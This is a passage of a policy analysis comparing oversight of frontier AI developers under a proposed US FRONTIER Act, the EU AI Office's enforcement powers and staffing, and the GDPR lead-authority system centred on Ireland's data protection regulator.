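The FRONTIER Act defines "good enough" as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Measuring what a model can do is work for experts, but deciding how many expected deaths a given economic benefit justifies is the kind of choice Majone would leave to elected politicians. The bill has a private organisation make that decision first. The Under Secretary's rules could narrow the organisation's discretion, but someone would still have to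 weigh the expected deaths against the benefits.

Verifiers would get much more access than METR and Redwood had in August. A very large developer must give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the assessment includes models the company uses only internally. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier has a week to say whether that response is adequate.

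But the text does not plainly require the developer to do what the verifier recommends. The government is supposed to specify in later rules when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until it does, the developer can describe an inadequate response, receive an opinion that it is inadequate, and send both to the government on time without breaking the law.

To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issue an emergency order. A verifier that sees such a risk must refer it within 72 hours. The Secretary can immediately issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by final orders of 90 days each. Every renewal requires a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can bring ten years in prison.

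A developer can demand a hearing, but the Secretary runs it. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one follows. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. can then set aside the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The drafters evidently feared that a judge would suspend an order during an emergency, but delaying review means a mistaken Secretary could halt a model for weeks. It seems at least as likely that a Secretary would fail to act when needed, and nothing in the bill lets Congress, a state or a verifier force the Secretary to act.

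The bill would have limited force abroad. It covers any developer whose activities touch American commerce, which could include a French or Chinese company, but it includes no arrangement with foreign regulators for getting verifiers into that company's offices. The 72-hour reporting deadline might have applied to the Medicare breach if that counted as a "loss of control", a term the bill doesn't define. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report only to the US government, because the bill creates no duty to tell a foreign government or the organisation whose computers an agent has entered.

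### From voters to verifier

American voters elect a president, who nominates a Secretary of Commerce for the Senate to confirm. Under this bill, the Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security without the Senate's consent, which most under secretaries in federal departments need. The Under Secretary would write the rules and license the verifiers. Each developer would choose which licensed verifier examines it, and that organisation's employees would do the work. Those employees would be five delegations away from the voters.

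Congress can monitor this chain in several ways. It receives each emergency order within three days and a yearly account of safety incidents, which the Under Secretary must anonymise and aggregate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, must study the verifier market every year, including how many verifiers hold licences and how independent they are of the industry. Committees can also summon the Secretary and the Under Secretary. The public sees less. Developers publish redacted versions of the verifiers' reports, and the government's copies are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

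The bill comes closest to direct public accountability in the role it gives state attorneys general. Any of them may opt in to receive incident reports, audit reports and verifiers' assessments, and may then sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. Most attorneys general are directly elected, and in November Democrats won the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Voters in those states could therefore have an official they elected who can read a developer's incident reports and take it to court.

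The federal attorney general can halt a state's case by suing over the same violations. The state's case resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. The bill has no safeguard against an administration friendly to a developer filing a weak case, settling it cheaply and leaving the state with little to pursue.

### A stricter law in Utah: a worked example

Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, is a good test of the two preemption clauses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a Utah office within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died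 in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back.

Suppose Utah passes it with one invented change, a deadline of 24 hours instead of 15 days, and Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with its 72-hour deadline.

| Part of the Utah law | Under the July clause | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents to Utah within 24 hours | Void | Stands, as stricter than 72 hours |
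| Publish a safety plan | Void | Stands only if more protective than the federal framework |
| Child protection plan | Stands, because the bill exempts laws protecting minors | Probably stands |
| Whistleblowers' right to sue | Probably stands, being outside the three covered areas | Probably stands |

Under the July clause, Utah's attorney general could opt in and read the reports developers send to the federal government, but Utah could not require its own reports, as it could under a federal floor. Without the hypothetical change, Utah's deadline would be weaker than the federal one, which would override it under either clause.

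The July text names nobody to settle such disputes, and Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by late November. By default, a federal judge would decide after a developer sued Utah or Utah sued a developer for refusing to comply. Under the July clause, the judge would ask whether Utah's rule imposes "new substantive obligations" in a covered area. "New" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that states adopt later. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan names the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the sponsors had the wider meaning in mind.

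With a floor, the judge has the harder task of deciding whether a state's rule is "more protective" than the federal one. Comparing 24 hours with 72 is easy, but suppose Utah also made developers publish their full test results, which the federal bill lets them redact for security. Publication would help outside researchers find mistakes, but it might also help attackers. Deciding whether Utah's rule is more protective would require a judgment about risk that courts are not well placed to make.

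Congress could give the decision to the Under Secretary, who would know the subject better. But the Under Secretary answers to the president, and an administration that called HB 286 "unfixable" could conclude that few state laws are more protective than federal rules. Who decides could therefore matter almost as much as whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling.

### One national rule or many

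The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues on economic grounds for a single rule. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, said on the December panel that states may define AI products differently and that the costs fall hardest on small businesses.

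These figures are weak evidence about frontier laws, because most state AI laws cover other things and no small business trains a model with $10^{26}$ operations. The three frontier statutes are also similar enough that the federal draft borrowed heavily from them, as DLA Piper notes. A real patchwork could still develop if twenty states passed audit laws and each wanted its own auditors, who would be hard to find because few people are qualified.

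Obernolte and Trahan make a better argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, where they point out that AI risks cross state lines. This is the spillover term in Oates's calculation, and it supports a national minimum, because people in a state with no frontier law can be harmed by a model that nobody audited. It doesn't obviously support a ceiling on state rules, because if Utah makes a developer more careful, people in other states also get some of the extra safety.

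However, a state's law can also burden people in other states. If one state could delay a model's release, people in the other 49 might have to wait for it without having had a say. That would be a serious objection to a state licensing system, but it is a much weaker objection to a duty to publish a plan or report an accident, which is what the existing laws mostly require.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework would also displace state laws, and it relies on certified outside assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises this sequence because it could leave a period with neither state laws nor assessors. Congress can abolish state laws in a day, but the assessors and their testing methods may take years to develop. The July bill has a similar problem. Its preemption clause would apply on enactment, but developers would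 have a year to publish frameworks and undergo audits, and very large developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the first suitable licence. A federal floor would mostly solve this, because almost any state law is more protective than a federal duty that hasn't taken effect.

State legislators say they act because Congress hasn't. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy, and much of SB 53 does reappear in the federal bill. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally and let courts resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary law.

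The two camps agree on more than it seems. Fiefia told the panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July clause divides authority in roughly the same way. The camps still disagree about whether Washington will handle those catastrophic risks, and whether a state may act if it doesn't. After three failed attempts to remove state rules without replacing them, states have some reason to want these questions settled in writing.

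### Verifiers that developers choose

Dean Ball, co-author of *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed licensed private governance in a 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

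The appeal of using a private body is deeper scrutiny, since it can pay salaries closer to those of the industry and change its tests without waiting for a new regulation. The FRONTIER Act keeps this structure but makes participation mandatory for very large developers and gives the legal protection to the verifiers. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it with clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few organisations might accept the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection also means the courts can do almost nothing about a verifier that was merely careless.

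That leaves the licence as the main discipline, and developers may prefer lenient verifiers. Let $V$ be what a verifier earns from one client and $L$ what its licence is worth. Let $q$ be the added chance of losing the client by being strict, and $p$ the added chance of losing the licence by being lenient. Strictness pays when

$$pL > qV.$$

A verifier with ten equal clients has $L = 10V$. If strictness raises its chance of losing one client by 30 percentage points, strictness is still more profitable once leniency raises its chance of losing its licence by more than 3 points. For a verifier with a single client, $L = V$ and that threshold is 30 points. There are probably fewer than a dozen very large developers in the world, so most verifiers would have very few clients.

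The bill raises $p$ in several ways. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record their concerns. The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one. The bill is weaker on $q$. It bans payment that depends on the result of the annual audit and leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later rules, but developers still choose and pay their verifiers.

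Keith reports that Utah lawmakers face the same problem. They are considering mandatory audits but don't know how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose their own auditors. One remedy would be for the Under Secretary to assign verifiers and pay them from a common levy, which would bring $q$ close to zero. Another is for a public body to inspect the private examiners regularly, as American law already requires for the auditors of listed companies.

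The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides neither remedy. AP reported that Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, would have government do the reviewing itself. Developers could then no longer choose their examiners, and the chain of accountability would be one step shorter. A committee of Congress could question the examiners' superiors about a bad review. But the government would have to hire all the examiners, and the risk of capture that Wills describes would move inside the agency. Private verification would reduce the need for government experts but not remove it, because somebody in government has to be able to tell a careful verifier from a lenient one. The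 June draft had set aside $300 million for CAISI. The July bill authorises no money for the Under Secretary beyond fees that cover the cost of registering developers.

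## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union has already given its AI Office the job of examining AI developers, while Congress is still arguing over who should do it. Since 2 August 2026, the Brussels office has had the power to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, test the models, require changes and, in an extreme case, take a model off the market in 27 countries. As far as the public record shows, it had only asked questions by early December.

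The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive. Every reference to the office in the AI Act counts as a reference to the Commission.

### One office for models, 27 states for most systems

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, treated AI mainly as a product safety issue. National authorities would check AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, much as they already checked toys and machines. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament and the member states, which were still working on the draft, added rules for the general-purpose models that such products run on. The finished law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), therefore has two enforcement systems.

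The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because a developer usually offers a model in all 27 member states and 27 national authorities examining it would mostly repeat one another's work. The states enforce most rules for AI systems, such as a recruiting tool, which a company may sell in a single country where a national authority can inspect it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this arrangement hybrid. The states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of them.

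Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with **systemic risk** must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

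In July 2026, an amending law known as the Omnibus moved more work to the AI Office. The office could already monitor an AI system if the same company had built both the system and its underlying model. Under the European Commission's amended text of Article 75, it is now the only authority for such systems, and also for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission wanted to spare developers from dealing with the office about the model and national authorities about the product. National authorities still oversee some sensitive uses.

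| Example | Who supervises it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | AI Office | The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models |
| ChatGPT | AI Office | OpenAI built both the system and the model |
| An AI feature inside Instagram | AI Office | Instagram is a very large online platform |
| A Spanish start-up's recruiting tool that uses an OpenAI model | Spanish authority | Different companies built the system and the model |
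| A developer's own tool for running a power grid | National authority | The Omnibus leaves critical infrastructure to the states |

The Spanish authority may find that OpenAI's model caused the recruiting tool's fault. If it can't get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system like ChatGPT can send the office a reasoned request, and the office has four months to say whether it will act.

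### From a question to a ban

The European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" in its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and will continue them after August. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's duties. Soares lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, while Meta refused and X signed only the safety and security chapter. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

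If talking isn't enough, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. *Article 92* then lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the answers were insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must consult the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the AI Office can demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what officials tested. METR and Redwood had no comparable legal right during their six days at OpenAI.

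The AI Office has weaker access to people. In cases about AI systems such as ChatGPT, it can also inspect premises and conduct interviews, according to Mondaq, and the amended Act adds penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, as PPC Land reports in *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. But Article 92 contains no equivalent right to question the engineers who trained a model. This gap is odd because the bank supervisors Wills describes learn a great deal from talking to staff.

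Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that refuses one risks a fine. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a shortage of evaluators would limit both what it can learn and what it can order. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of pursuing the case.

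In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission block a model's release before it has opened formal proceedings. It needs only an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This is a strong power for procedural rules. The Act asked the Commission for detailed arrangements and safeguards for its fining procedure, and a blocked developer could argue that a power to block releases goes well beyond that.

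For a provider with worldwide annual turnover $T$, the highest possible fine is

$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03\,T,\ 15\text{ million euros}).$$

For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is a percentage of turnover. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information or access, but the European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the same 3 per cent ceiling for every kind of violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also see the evidence, although some confidential documents are open only to its outside lawyers and experts.

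### Reach without a treaty

*EU begins enforcing AI Act, expanding oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains that the Act applies to any provider that makes a general-purpose model available in the Union. The EU therefore needed no treaty to bring Californian developers under these rules. A provider based elsewhere must normally appoint a representative inside the EU to deal with the authorities. If the provider ignores the authorities, it can lose access to a market of about 450 million people.

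The AI Office cannot send inspectors abroad, but it can partly make up for this by making remote access to a model a condition of selling it in Europe. If the Office finds a fault and the developer fixes it for all users, people outside Europe benefit too.

Market access gives the EU much less influence over a developer that keeps its model out of Europe, even though agents running on that model can still break into a European company's computers.

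### The people available

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes the 36 as the unit that evaluates models, so that figure is probably a slightly different count of the safety team.

The Commission had proposed the other 38 as additional posts for enforcement. According to Soares, they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although AP reported them as an expansion already under way. If all 38 went to the safety team, it would roughly double in size, but nobody has promised to put them there.

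If the existing 38 safety staff concentrated on a dozen developers, each developer would get about three people. That is more than the regional bodies in the first section's invented example could offer, but fewer than the single shared body could. Three people can read a company's safety reports closely and run some tests. They could hardly provide the continuous supervision that Bennett recommends, especially since the same team also has to prepare guidance and follow new research. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

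Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The Commission has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It can appoint Panel members to evaluate a model or recruit others through an open call. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on capture. But many of the people who best understand frontier models have recently worked for the companies that build them, so the Commission will have fewer evaluators to choose from if it applies the check strictly.

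It is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let officials check some of what they now have to take on trust. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticises the Act for basing its most demanding duties on developers' own declarations, such as how much computing power they used.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests, which rules out the date of 29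 August given by Mondaq.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One set required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The other set covered training data summaries and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries or taken part in informal talks. Most recipients therefore seem to have got questions about copyright and training data rather than dangerous capabilities.

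Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company may leave a simple request unanswered in cases about AI systems, but a model provider would be unwise to assume from the title that it can do the same, because Article 101 allows a fine for not complying with a request under Article 91.

By early December the Omnibus and the procedural rules were in force. Apart from its further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission does not appear to have announced any use of its powers over models, such as an evaluation, an order or a fine.

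Four months is a short time for a new regulator. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened a case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after the case opened. At that speed, a developer could replace a frontier model before a case about it ended.

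### The Meroni doctrine

Parliament had wanted a more independent office. Its June 2023 negotiating position proposed an AI Office outside the Commission, with its own legal personality, though its main role would have been to coordinate national authorities. Giving such a body the power to withdraw models would have raised a legal problem that predates the Union.

In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the Court of Justice ruled in its favour. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion so wide that the other body ends up making policy,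 because that would shift responsibility away from the institution to which the treaty gave it. This rule, known as the **Meroni doctrine**, has limited what EU agencies can do ever since.

The Court softened the doctrine in January 2014. An EU regulation allowed an agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to ban short selling (betting that prices will fall) in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed because the regulation set conditions. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that had cross-border effects and that national authorities hadn't dealt with adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and its measures expired unless renewed.

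Deciding whether a market is in danger still takes considerable judgment. Since 2014, then, an agency has been able to make difficult decisions about companies if the law carefully states when and how. A new anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt is due to start directly supervising about 40 financial companies in 2028.

The AI Act is less precise than the short-selling rules. Marcelin's examples of systemic risk include harm to democratic processes and to economic security. An official could not easily use a list of conditions to decide how much political manipulation justifies withdrawing a model. If an independent agency made that decision under the Act's present wording, the first developer it restricted would have good reason to sue. The Commission avoids this problem by making the decision itself, and any outside experts it hires only evaluate the model.

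### The Commission's other interests

The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the whole Union and promotes Europe's own AI industry. The commissioners are collectively responsible for its decisions, so those trying to get American tariffs lowered would share responsibility for a fine against an American developer.

The United States has made that connection openly. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed a competition fine on Google while it waited for lower American car tariffs. Within days, the Commission imposed the fine of nearly €3 billion.

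In that case, trade pressure seems to have affected the timing more than the outcome. Timing matters more with a dangerous model, which can do harm in the weeks while a fine is delayed. But there is no good evidence that trade pressure explains the AI Office's caution so far. A small team with new powers would probably have started by asking questions anyway.

### Who can question the Commission

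European voters elect the Parliament, which elects the Commission's president and approves the other commissioners as a group. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, delegates to a director-general, who delegates to the head of the AI Office, who delegates to the evaluators. The evaluators are five delegations away from the voters, as a private verifier's employees would be under the FRONTIER Act. Unlike those employees, they work for a public body.

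Members of Parliament can question Virkkunen themselves, so the AI Office has the direct public accountability that most international bodies lack. But Parliament's strongest sanction is to force the whole Commission to resign, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. It can't dismiss Virkkunen alone. Parliament has never passed such a motion, although Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in 1999 when it looked likely to lose one. Parliament would be very unlikely to remove the commissioners responsible for trade, farming and competition because the AI Office had mishandled one model. Its shared control of the budget is more useful, because it can argue for the 38 posts or attach conditions to them.

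Three advisory bodies follow the AI Office's work closely, but none can overrule it. The AI Board represents the member states. The Scientific Panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model, after which the AI Office may evaluate the model but doesn't have to. The Advisory Forum brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups.

The Board, the Panel and the Forum all depend on the Commission to some degree. It selects the Panel's experts, and the AI Office is the Board's secretariat, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. They gained a little independence in November 2026, when the Board endorsed rules for electing its own chair and the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from a civil liberties group and one from a technology company, according to Uuk. In Bovens's terms, these bodies can question the AI Office and judge its work, but others must impose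 any consequences.

The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows, and it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But it mostly hears from companies that think the Commission has been too strict. Someone who thinks the Commission has been too lenient must usually show that a decision concerns them directly and individually, a test the Court has read very narrowly since 1963. A person worried about a model that millions of people use will almost never meet that test.

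### What an ordinary resident can do

Suppose a nurse in Lisbon believes that a developer released a model without properly assessing whether it could help someone attack hospital computers. The EU offers several ways to complain, but none lets her file a formal complaint against the developer for that failure.

| Route | Who can use it | Can it challenge a model provider's safety assessment? |
|---|---|---|
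| AI Act complaints tool | Anyone | No, it covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| National authority | Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation | Not directly, but the authority can ask the Commission to act |
| Downstream complaints channel | Companies that build products on the model | Yes |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | Yes, and anonymously |
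| European Ombudsman | Any EU citizen or resident | No, it covers only the Commission's own conduct |

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* expressly excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. The nurse could use it if ChatGPT failed to tell her that she was talking to a machine, because that complaint would be about an AI system rather than a model. She could also write to her member of Parliament. If the Commission mishandled her letter, the Ombudsman could investigate and recommend a remedy, but couldn't order one. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office follows concerns raised by citizens, which is welcome but gives her no right to an answer.

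Companies that build on someone else's model have a right to complain to the European Commission, as its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear from the complainant before closing them. However, PPC Land points out that complainants must give their names and that the developer can obtain access to the file. This makes the channel risky to use, and a start-up may not want to accuse the supplier it depends on.

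Letting recognised research groups and consumer organisations complain on behalf of the public would add little work and would give people like the nurse somebody to approach. Few residents could know whether a developer had assessed a model properly, and complaints about bad chatbot advice could overwhelm a small office, but these concerns don't justify excluding such organisations, some of which test models themselves.

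### Would an independent agency do better?

An agency outside the Commission could have a fixed-term director whom commissioners couldn't remove for upsetting Washington. The agency could also concentrate on AI instead of balancing safety against a trade agreement. This is the best argument for Parliament's original idea of independence, and the threats after the Google fine strengthen it.

But tariffs would hurt European exporters no matter who signed the decision, and the governments would still feel the pressure. An agency would probably have a board of government representatives, which would bring that pressure into the agency and add another step between voters and evaluators. It would need to recruit from the same small group of experts. Passing a law to create it could take years, while the AI Office already has its powers.

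The EU could divide the work better by following its system for medicines. Scientists working through the European Medicines Agency assess a new drug and publish their reasoning, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise it. An AI agency could evaluate models and publish as much as security allowed, while the Commission decided whether to restrict them. That would probably satisfy Meroni, since the agency would make no binding policy choice, and it fits Majone's division between expert work and political decisions. If the Commission then ignored a warning that a model could disable power grids, Parliament could ask whether tariffs were the reason.

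The EU could try this on a small scale by giving the Scientific Panel its own staff and requiring the Commission to publish a reply to each alert. A fully independent regulator with the power to withdraw models would make more sense once the law can state fairly precisely when a model is too dangerous to sell, because judges could then check the regulator's decisions against that standard.

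## European data protection: one lead authority for each company

The EU made the opposite choice for personal data from the one it later made for general-purpose AI models. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, one national authority leads the oversight of each company for the whole EU. Google, Meta, TikTok, Microsoft, LinkedIn and X all have their main European establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission, which had 295 staff at the end of 2025, is the main overseer of how they treat the data of people across Europe.

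### How the one-stop shop works

Lawyers call this arrangement the **one-stop shop** because it spares a company from dealing with 27 regulators. Under Article 56, the lead authority is the one in the state where the company has its main establishment. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that this is usually where the company has its central administration or makes its main decisions about data. A company can therefore influence who supervises it by choosing where to put its European head office.

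If Ireland's authority leads on a company, someone in Portugal can still complain to the Portuguese authority, which forwards her complaint to the Irish one and acts as her intermediary. Two-thirds of the cross-border complaints that Ireland leads on have come through another country's authority.

Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection" (EDPB 2021). If the lead authority won't accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, settles the dispute under Article 65. The board needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if it cannot reach two-thirds within two months. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

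In an emergency, Article 66 lets any authority concerned take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. The authority can also ask the board for an urgent decision if it thinks final measures are needed.

If a complaint fails, the authority that first received it issues the rejection, so the complainant can challenge it in her own country's courts. This protection is sensible but less useful while a complaint is still undecided.

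### From a complaint in 2013 to a fine in 2023

In June 2013 Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The complaint is older than the GDPR, but it eventually led to the largest fine under that law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | Schrems complains in Dublin, and the Irish commissioner declines to investigate |
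| October 2015 | The Court of Justice strikes down the EU–US arrangement for data transfers |
| December 2015 | Schrems files a revised complaint |
| 16 July 2020 | The Court strikes down the replacement arrangement and limits the use of standard contract clauses |
| August 2020 | The Irish authority opens its own inquiry into Facebook's transfers |
| July 2022 | It sends a draft decision to the other authorities |
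| January 2023 | It refers their objections to the board |
| 13 April 2023 | The board adopts its binding decision |
| 12 May 2023 | The Irish authority adopts the final decision |
| 22 May 2023 | The board and the authority announce a fine of €1.2 billion |

The fine formally came from the authority's own inquiry, which ran alongside Schrems's complaint. The Irish draft would have ordered Meta, Facebook's parent, to suspend the transfers, but not fined it. Four of the 47 authorities consulted (Germany alone has more than a dozen) objected that Meta should also be fined. The board therefore had to decide whether to add a fine and an order covering data Meta had already transferred, according to the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA*. It added both. In the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023), the board's chair, Andrea Jelinek, called the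 infringement very serious because the transfers were "systematic, repetitive and continuous".

Most of the delay came before the other authorities had a draft to vote on. The long wait before August 2020 was largely due to the two cases at the Court of Justice. The Irish authority then took about 22 months to produce a draft, including about eight months in which Facebook challenged the inquiry in the Irish High Court. The objections, the board's ruling and the final decision took another ten months.

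The decision also affected Meta less than the headlines suggested. In July 2023 the Commission approved a new framework for transfers to the United States, which eased Meta's obligation to stop them, as ISW Legal's *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine over EU–US data transfers* (2023) notes. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the total that all companies have paid the Irish authority at barely €20 million, so Meta had still not paid its fine more than three years after the decision.

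### Speed and depth in Dublin

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, calculated in 2021 that 98 per cent of the major EU cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. In 2023 it added that the board had overruled about three-quarters of Ireland's decisions in EU cases. When the Irish authority asked its government for more money, it complained of an "(unfair) narrative of recent years from which we are now emerging", according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025).

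The authority's more recent record partly supports both sides. By the end of 2025, it had closed 1,519 (79 per cent) of the 1,927 valid cross-border complaints on which it led. That is far better than the ICCL's figure for major cases would suggest, although the two measures aren't comparable. But it received 315 such complaints in 2025 and closed 208, so the backlog grew by about a hundred, to roughly 400.

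Of those 208 complaints, 163 ended in an amicable settlement. Many complaints come from people seeking their own data, and a settlement can be the quickest way for them to get it. But settlements do little to show whether a company treats millions of other people the same way, and the ICCL has criticised the authority for settling so many complaints against companies that keep attracting them.

Large investigations take much longer. The authority finished only one large cross-border inquiry in 2025 and had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of that year. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million over location data, after an investigation that began in 2020 (The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026)). The complaints behind the case dated from 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection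 watchdogs* (2026). Another 2018 complaint, about Meta's refusal to hand over a user's data, reached a preliminary draft decision only in October 2025. Meta challenged the draft in court two months later.

The size of the authority's recent fines makes it hard to call the authority lenient. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. National authorities across Europe imposed €1.15 billion in fines that year, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, so Ireland accounted for almost half.

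The Irish authority has collected less than half of one per cent of the roughly €4.5 billion in fines it has imposed since 2018. A court must confirm each fine before the authority can collect it, and the large companies appeal. In 2025 the authority collected €125,000, all of it from a Dublin education board that accepted the findings. Companies may still change their practices to avoid future fines, but the payments so far give them little reason to do so quickly.

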